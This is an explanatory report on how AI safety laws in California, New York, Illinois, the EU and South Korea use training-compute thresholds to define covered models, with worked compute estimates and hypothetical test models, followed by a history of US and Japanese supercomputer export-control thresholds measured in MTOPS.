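# AI safety tiers and the widely used systems that fall outside them

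## How safety rules choose which systems to cover

Many AI safety rules apply only to a top tier of systems. A tier is a class of systems or companies that a rule gives its own duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union and California have each created such a tier for general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots and coding assistants. The systems that most people and firms use may be cheaper or older than those in the tier. Whether that matters depends first on how the rule defines the tier.

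A safety tier is defined by a trigger, the measurable property that puts a system in the tier, and a threshold, the value of that property at which the duties begin. California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on catastrophic risks from AI, uses training compute as its trigger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and a model above it is a "frontier model" under the law. (In general use, the phrase means one of the most capable models of its time.) The EU's AI Act uses the same trigger with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

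Other fields of law also use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that the state's governor convened, gives the example of American banks, which face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve once they hold $250 billion in assets. A business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue can be exempt from the record-keeping requirements of the Fair Labor Standards Act.

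An uncovered system is one in real use to which a tier's duties do not apply. Most uncovered systems are no cause for concern. "Coverage gap" is a narrower term for the difference between the systems that carry the risk a rule is meant to address and the systems its trigger selects. Whether a gap exists therefore depends on the rule's aim. For example, a law on biological weapons does not cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but this is not a gap in the law.

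### Why regulators use tiers

Safety rules limit which systems they cover partly to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. In SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to follow the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. Training compute suits that purpose because it rises with spending. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, so a developer above the higher threshold can probably afford a compliance team. A high threshold also limits how many models regulators must oversee with their limited staff. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had done so when the article appeared.

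Tiers also direct attention to the worst risks, and the case for basing them on compute rests on a series of loose correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused and attracts more people who rely on it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, then test the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs.

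Rules also differ in how early a developer can tell whether they apply. A developer plans its computing budget before training, so it can know in advance whether a compute-based rule will apply and can, for instance, protect the model against theft during training. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the point at which a developer can tell a trigger's "determination time." When definitions are revised, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether developers could tell before training that a new definition would cover them.

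Counting users would be the most direct way to catch popular systems, but safety rules rarely use it as the first filter. Heim and Koessler see merit in pairing the number of users with compute, but point out that nobody knows that number before deployment. This objection matters for duties that apply during training, but hardly for those that begin after release, such as incident reporting. The EU's Digital Services Act already singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

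Some critics reject compute as a proxy for risk altogether. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025) cites the risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It needed only modest computing power, but it wrongly flagged minority and low-income families. The results included unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides. Heim and Koessler accept that harms of this kind exist and assign them to other rules, which depend on what a system does rather than on how much compute went into it. That is a good answer only where such rules are in force. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes a middle course, in which compute may count for more in rules for developers, and the number of users may count for more in rules for the firms that deploy a model.

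### Counting training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method note of a research group that tracks AI models, explains the factor of 6 used to estimate training compute. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four, for a total of six.

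Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

And one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train a large model in the Llama 3 family. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and about 50 times the compute used for a small model in the same family, which is at about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Both models are below California's threshold.

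For mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters count in the compute estimate, because these models consist partly of many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists an open model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. If all 400 billion parameters were active, it would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the threshold.

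The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) allow this kind of estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider may instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. An error of 30 per cent would not change the status of a model at a fourteenth of the threshold, but it could change that of a model close to the threshold.

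### Four ways out of a tier

A popular system can fall outside the rules simply because it took little compute to train. Training methods improve, and the Institute for Law & AI's article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Developers also have commercial reasons to build small models. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than was optimal for the training budget because this gave better performance for a given running cost. Low running costs attract customers, so the small size that helps keep a model under the threshold may also help make it popular.

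Lawmakers often exempt products already on the market, either temporarily or permanently, a practice known as grandfathering. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, released in July 2024, is far above the threshold but still qualifies for the delay. SB 53 has a milder form of grandfathering, since its transparency reports are due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

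A system may also derive from a covered one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability at lower cost. The Commission's guidelines leave the compute that trained the large model out of the small model's total, but they do count the compute used to generate private training data. Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, raises a similar problem. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a firm that modifies a model may itself take on a provider's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than it takes to train a top-tier model from scratch. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took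 around 1 per cent of the original compute, so very few modifiers would have come near a third.

Finally, a system may belong to a category the drafters did not consider. *Beyond Training* (2026) shows that the existing thresholds count training compute but leave out inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can make a model more capable without adding to its training total by letting it compute for longer on each question. Specialised models can also fall outside the rules. SB 53 covers only models that have broad training data and can adapt to many tasks, which leaves out a tool that only designs molecules. When researchers set one such tool, MegaSyn, to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, did cover some specialised models,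 setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

One system can fall outside a tier for several of these reasons at once. The 8-billion-parameter Llama that Meta released in July 2024 took little compute to train, it predates the AI Act's duties, and Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve it. A lower threshold would address only the first of these reasons.

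None of this requires anyone to break or evade a rule. A developer evades a rule when it arranges its work or its accounting to stay under the threshold while keeping the capability the rule targets. Heim and Koessler think this is hard to do with compute, because a developer that trains with less of it by the same methods gets a weaker model. They regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than circumvention. But without a developer's internal documents, a regulator will struggle to tell whether the developer made a small, efficient model to avoid regulation or only to save on electricity.

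Weak enforcement is a separate failure, in which the rule covers the system but nobody makes the developer comply. For the first year of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the Commission had no power to fine anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the regimes it reviewed rely on compute figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them. More inspectors would help with weak enforcement and some evasion, but not with a coverage gap, because a model outside the rule doesn't violate it.

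### Why the amount of use matters

A tier based on training compute does not account for how many people use a model. The expected number of harms is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of harm in each use. Suppose a covered model is 100 times as likely as an uncovered model to cause harm in any one use, but the uncovered model is used 1,000 times as often. The uncovered model would then be expected to cause 10 times as many harms.

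| | Covered model | Uncovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected harms | 10 | 100 |
| Total, if each of the covered model's harms is 1,000 times as severe | 10,000 | 100 |

The safer model, which falls outside the tier, causes ten times as many harms as the covered model. But if each of the covered model's harms is more than ten times as severe, the covered model does more total damage, and the tier covers the right one. If each is 1,000 times as severe, for example, the covered model's total is 100 times the other's.

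Much of the disagreement over compute tiers concerns that last row. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A law with that aim is not meant to address small harms, even in large numbers. But the reversal depends on the assumption that the widely used model causes only minor harms. If one in ten of its 100 harms were as severe as those of the covered model, its total would rise to 10,090, and the two would be level. Regulators can count common harms as they occur, but they have much less evidence for estimating the rate of rare, severe ones, and the comparison depends on that rate.

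The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. Developers are encouraged, but not required, to report critical incidents involving these models. However, the enacted text includes a formal finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

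## Which models current AI laws cover

California's definition of a frontier model has become the standard for American state laws. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. South Korea uses the same threshold as the states but adds two conditions.

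### The American state laws

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has two levels of duties. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also tell the state within 15 days about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over the model that injures or kills someone.

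The heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to produce the basic report but not the framework.

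New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced much of its text with wording from California's law. The original act set a minimum compute cost of $100 million and also covered models distilled from frontier models. The amendments removed both provisions, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, and it requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

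Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its thresholds as materially identical to those of California and New York. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which no other state requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements for audits and safety frameworks start a year later. California's was the only one of the three laws that developers had to obey in December 2026.

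All three laws regulate the developer of a model, not the firms that build products on it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a company that only uses, hosts or licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. A bank that builds its customer service on another company's frontier model therefore has no duties under the RAISE Act, however many customers use the service.

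### The EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of free, open-source models in the lower tier need only the copyright policy and the summary. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video.

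The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider must then also test the model (including by trying to defeat its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

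The EU threshold is less rigid than the American one. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that does not meet the threshold, which puts it in the tier.

The EU postponed some of the Act's duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit, or as safety parts of regulated products. The duties for sensitive uses move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026.

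South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has a top tier for "high-performance" AI. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model belongs to this tier only if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, represents the state of the art, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The developer of such a model must manage risks throughout the model's life and report safety incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours.

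This tier may be empty. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. However, the Center for Data Innovation names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Either officials thought Grok 3 and its successors failed one of the other two conditions, or they did not accept the estimates of their compute. Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and in December 2026 the ministry was still in a grace period of at least a year in which it generally does not investigate or fine companies. Parliament has since amended the Act, but the changes that took effect in July 2026 concerned public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀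 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026), a Korean newspaper's review of the law's first six months.

### Six test models

The table applies the five laws to six hypothetical models and shows whether each model, as released, brings top-tier duties for the company that released it. We assume that every company earns more than $500 million a year, so that revenue does not decide any case. "No" in the EU column means only that the top tier does not apply; the basic duties for general-purpose models may still apply.

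| Test model | California | New York | Illinois | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open-weight model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No | No | No |
| Small model distilled from a covered one, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no | No | Probably no |
| 2024 model still in wide use, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | From August 2027, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No |
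| Another company's fine-tuned version of a covered model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Probably no | No | Possibly |
| Top-performing model, 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Not until further training takes it past 10^26 | As California | As California | Yes | As California |
| Popular model, 10^24 FLOP, 200 million users | No | No | No | Only by designation | No |

The training compute of the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirty-third of the others. All five laws count only training compute, so inference compute doesn't change the table. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in one that samples or reasons repeatedly.

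Whether the three state laws cover a distilled model depends on whether the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's total. The laws count the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A small model that learns from a large one's answers has its own training run, so the natural reading leaves out the large model's compute. That reading is stronger in New York, where the legislature removed distilled models from the law and a court would hesitate to read them back in. The answer is less clear if the developer makes the small model by pruning, which means deleting parts of the large one and training what remains. The large model is then arguably a "preceding foundation model" that the developer has modified, in which case its compute would count.

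In the EU, the large model's work on private training data does count. Suppose the small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose also that the large model has 400 billion active parameters and wrote 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the writing adds:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

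The total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. The small model would cross the threshold only if the large one generated more than 10 trillion tokens for it, more than the small model's entire training set.

No model from 2024 can be a frontier model under the state laws unless its developer has since trained it a great deal further, because the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, Grok 3, came out in 2025. The EU threshold covers the larger 2024 models, but their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider could argue that this deadline also applies to an updated version of a 2024 model, because the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model's life.

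By then the provider may be able to leave the top tier. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which improve every year. A model that was close to the best in 2024 will be far behind in August 2027, even if millions of people still use it. The Act allows providers to rebut the presumption only "exceptionally", and the Commission may refuse to treat age as an exception. If it accepts age as an exception, the grace period will have delayed the duties until the provider could avoid them entirely.

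If another company fine-tunes the covered model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 1 per cent of the original compute, the result is a frontier model in California and New York, because the original training run counts towards its total. But the company that releases it is not a frontier developer, because both laws reserve that term for a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The original developer must publish a report on its own releases, but not on another company's. It must also report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but neither law makes clear whether that includes a version another company has altered.

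Illinois is less clear about whether fine-tuners are covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final one, defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications include the original training run, so a regulator could argue that a fine-tuner qualifies even if someone else paid for most of the compute. The more natural reading is that the developer must have used that much computing power itself, which would put Illinois in line with the other two states.

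Under the EU's one-third test for modifiers, the threshold for this model is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 30 times what the company used. The test is easy to apply but is a poor measure of danger, because a company can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking with a tiny fraction of that compute. South Korea's guidelines depend more directly on the effect of the change. According to Eichen, a downstream company can become responsible if it fine-tunes a model in a way that alters the system's scope or risk profile, or if it retrains at least a third of the parameters. The fine-tuned model would therefore be covered in South Korea if the original met all three conditions there, but in January 2026 the government doubted that any model did.

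**The model just under 10^26.** At 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, this model is 5 per cent short of the threshold in the state laws. Those laws count all of a developer's training, so another 6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, would raise the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and make the updated version a frontier model. The developer may be covered sooner, because the California and New York definitions include anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed the threshold. If the developer stops at 9.5 × 10^25, it has no duties in any of the three states, even if its model outperforms every covered one. The model is also outside South Korea's tier, which excludes any model that fails the compute condition, however advanced it is. Only the EU covers this model outright, and a provider could hardly persuade the Commission that a top-performing model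 is inferior to the most advanced ones.

No state law bases its coverage on a model's number of users. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the number of registered end-users among the criteria the Commission should consider when it designates a model. The other criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model with 200 million users would very likely pass that threshold.

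The Commission must still find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models before designating it, and the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could therefore object that popularity is not enough. The business-user test also works poorly for open-weight models, because a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers does not have to register with anyone.

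South Korea also has a user threshold, but it triggers a much smaller duty. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it has at least a million daily users there, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. High revenue also triggers this requirement. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact, but the requirement does not include testing the company's model for dangerous abilities.

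### Is the gap intended?

Some defenders of narrow frontier laws think most of these "no" answers are correct. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that frontier laws are about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Like Heim and Koessler, it leaves other harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, to laws on how people use a system. If such laws apply to every model, they protect a popular chatbot's users even when the chatbot is outside the top tier.

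The American laws fit this account fairly well, since they define catastrophic risk narrowly and New York dropped its clause on distilled models. New York's change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the amendments adopted California's definition as a whole, and lawmakers may have cared more about having one rule for both states than about the safety of distilled models. The EU's law fits less well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by another think tank, CSIS, finds that the EU's top tier also addresses large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental harm. A widely used model could plausibly cause some of these harms without being among the most capable.

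The argument also depends on what the use-based laws require. These laws base a company's duties on its product, so the company would have the same duties whichever of the six test models it put to a given use.

| Use of any of the six models | Main duties | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot in California | Disclose that it is an AI where users could be misled; follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors to take breaks | The chatbot's operator |
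| Automated hiring decisions in California, from January 2027 | Give notice; in many cases offer a way to opt out; explain the decision on request | The employer |
| Hiring software in the EU, from December 2027 | Manage risks; keep logs; ensure human oversight | Mostly the software's provider |
| Chatbot or image generator in the EU | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI; mark generated content | The system's provider |
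| Chatbot or image generator in South Korea | Give users notice; label generated content | The company offering the service |

The companion-chatbot duties come from California's SB 243, enacted in 2025. They matter for the popular test model because many of its company's 200 million users may talk to the chatbot about suicide. SB 53 requires nothing of that company, but SB 243 requires it to have a protocol for such conversations if the product counts as a companion chatbot. SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. California's rules on automated decisions likewise apply to an employer whether it screens applicants with a frontier model or the cheap open-weight one. For these kinds of harm, the defence of the gap is sound, at least in California.

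Elsewhere, the duties are late or cover very little. The EU's high-risk rules will not apply to hiring software until December 2027, and systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore also increases the number of systems that escape the rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the EU did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Generators on the market before August 2026 had only until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a much shorter grace period than older general-purpose models received.

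South Korea's equivalent of the EU's high-risk category is "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as healthcare, loans and hiring. Eichen explains that a system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. Jie reports that in January 2026 the government knew of no domestic service in the category. By the government's account, both the tier for powerful models and the category for sensitive uses were empty when the law took effect, which left the duties to give notice and label content. During the consultation on the draft decree, civil society groups had already called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

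Use-based laws also place many duties on companies that did not build the model. An employer can tell applicants that it uses AI, but it cannot easily find out what the model learned in training or whether the developer tested it for bias. Eichen advises Korean operators of high-impact systems to ask the developer for documents on the model's training and testing. The developer of an open-weight model may have none to provide, because the EU AI Act does not require developers of free, open-source models below the top tier to give documentation to firms that build on them.

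### Risks outside both sets of laws

Neither the frontier laws nor the use-based ones cover catastrophic misuse of an uncovered model. Suppose someone downloads the open-weight model, fine-tunes it to find software vulnerabilities and uses it to attack a hospital network. The attacker commits a crime, but no law in either group would have required the developer to test for this ability beforehand, because the state frontier laws do not apply and the rules on companion chatbots and hiring are irrelevant.

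The state laws would not require anyone to report the attack either. All three define a catastrophic risk as one from an incident "involving a frontier model", and they limit critical safety incidents in the same way. If an attack with the open-weight model killed 60 people, it would exceed the laws' figure of 50 deaths but still not be a critical safety incident. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models, but New York's amended text does not. Excluding such attacks is a coverage gap in the strict sense, because mass casualties are the harm the laws aim to prevent.

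Use-based laws apply most easily to products with one clear purpose, such as an AI companion or a hiring tool. They are also harder to apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because a single agent may send emails, write code and buy things in one afternoon. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports criticism that South Korea's AI law does not make clear who has which duties, and that it lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI causes an accident by acting on its own.

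The most serious omission in the American laws is the capable model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, because it may be as dangerous as the covered models it competes with. Its developer might still let the federal government test it. CSIS describes pre-release testing agreements with five companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) and a framework for pre-release access that a presidential order created in June 2026. But that framework is voluntary, so the developer could decline to take part and release the model in all three states without publishing any assessment of whether it helps people make biological weapons.

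## Export controls on computers and AI chips

Export controls have used performance thresholds for much longer than AI safety laws have. The United States has restricted exports of computers above a set speed since the early 1990s, and exports of AI chips since 2022. Export controls aim to keep products from certain buyers, whereas AI safety laws place duties on developers. But both depend on thresholds that must be revised as technology improves, and the history of export controls shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date.

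### Measuring computers in MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate exports of about ten of the fastest machines, which they listed by name. They did not publish the terms. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, reports that manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

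MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a computer's rating from its hardware specifications, without running a program on it. The formula weighted operations by the length of the numbers involved, counting a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. This made ratings easy to compare across designs, but Goodman and colleagues point out that the formula ignored memory size and could not rate a network of computers. Two machines with the same rating could therefore differ greatly in how useful they were for a given task.

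The threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. The US government had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not agree. In January 1996 the Commerce Department began to set different limits for four tiers of countries. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 included much of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Tier 3 consisted of about 50 countries where the government feared military use or resale, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The rules in effect banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

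Tier 3 initially had limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. A November 1997 law also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, even to a civilian buyer. If any of several government departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service, and from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office.

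| Announced | Tier 2 licence limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 licence limit, civilian buyers | Tier 3 notification level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000, from January 1996 | None; 2,000 under the 1997 law |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300, at once | 6,500, from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000, at once | 28,000, from February 2001 |
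| January 2001 | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000, from March 2001 | Same as licence limit |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000, from March 2002 | Same as licence limit |

In 1992, 195 MTOPS became the American definition of a supercomputer. By 2002, the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold, which is equivalent to doubling every year. But the government made no change between January 1996 and July 1999, and then announced five increases in two and a half years.

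Most of the computers covered by the rules did not need a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 4,092 high-performance computers approved for export to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Of these, 141 (3.4 per cent) required a licence. The rest only had to pass the ten-day notification.

### Ordinary products above the limit

Workstations had exceeded the first threshold by 1993. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that February, an employee asked him to raise the limit because her company was building workstations that exceeded it. Six years later, a personal computer also exceeded an export threshold.

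Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 in August 1999. GAO lists the 400 MHz version of its Motorola processor at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3. AMD's 700 MHz Athlon, a chip for ordinary PCs, also exceeded the limit, at 2,130. Apple ran an advertisement about this in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said that the US government had classified it as a weapon. Civilians in China could buy one without a licence, provided that no department objected to the notification. Buyers in Western Europe faced no restriction.

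In July 1999, a month before Apple launched the G4, the government announced the president's decision to raise both the military limit and the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, which would have freed the G4. But the 1997 law required a six-month wait before a new notification level took effect, and the government delayed both increases until early 2000. The G4 was therefore still subject to a limit that the government already considered obsolete.

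In April 2000, a month after Sony launched the PlayStation 2, Japan's trade ministry placed the console under export controls because its graphics processor was fast enough that it might help guide a missile. Exporters needed permission for all but small shipments. Sony still launched the console in North America that October, so the control mainly added paperwork. The concern about military use had some basis, though, since in 2003 a supercomputing centre in Illinois linked about 70 of the consoles into a scientific computer for roughly $50,000.

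### When a threshold makes sense

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart devised a test for deciding whether any threshold could work. They began with three premises of export control: some applications important to national security need powerful computers, hostile countries are able to pursue those applications, and the computers can be controlled. The controls have no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and no effect if the third is.

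From these premises the authors derived a range of valid thresholds:

performance that can no longer be controlled < threshold < least performance that the applications of concern need

The lower bound is the more powerful of two machines: the best Western computer that governments cannot keep track of, and the best one that countries of concern can obtain elsewhere or build themselves. In 1995 the Western machines set the bound, because they had overtaken nearly all the computers built in Russia, China and India. A threshold below this bound burdens sellers without denying anything to a determined buyer. The upper bound is the computing power required by the least demanding application that still needs more than uncontrollable machines can offer. A threshold above that level would let a hostile country buy a computer that it could use and could not otherwise get.

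Whether a computer was controllable depended on factors such as its size, its price, the number sold, the use of independent dealers and the ease of upgrading it. Silicon Graphics sold one server model for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could import the two-processor version, which was below the limit, and add processors later without the company's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once thousands had been sold and a second-hand market had developed.

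To find the upper bound, they asked military engineers what was the least powerful computer that could do their work. Some projects in radar imaging and acoustic sensors for submarine warfare needed about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group of projects, including military weather forecasting, needed about 10,000.

| Year | No longer controllable (MTOPS) | Least demanding group still protected | Valid range |
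|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200–7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 4,800–7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 7,600–10,000 |

In 1996, a limit of 6,000 MTOPS would have been above the 4,800 that anyone could obtain and below the 7,000 that the first group of applications needed. By 1997, anyone would have been able to obtain 7,600, so no limit could have protected that group any longer. The government would then have had to stop trying to protect those applications and raise the limit to between 7,600 and 10,000.

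In January 1996, the government set the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 at 7,000, the top of the range. This was defensible for one year. The paper had recommended a review at least every 12 months, but the limit stayed in place for three and a half years and was below the projected lower bound for at least the last two. The military limit of 2,000 was below the bound from the start. It was useful mainly as a reason to examine a sale, since a military buyer could get a faster machine by other means.

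The range also tends to close from both sides. Uncontrollable computers become faster every year, while better software reduces the computing power that a given task requires. Only new, more demanding applications can reopen it. By 1995, most of the roughly 600 military research projects in the study's database needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and the authors concluded that basic nuclear weapons design could no longer justify the controls. Three years later a follow-up study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found hardware controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past". (CISAC is the Stanford security centre that published both studies.)

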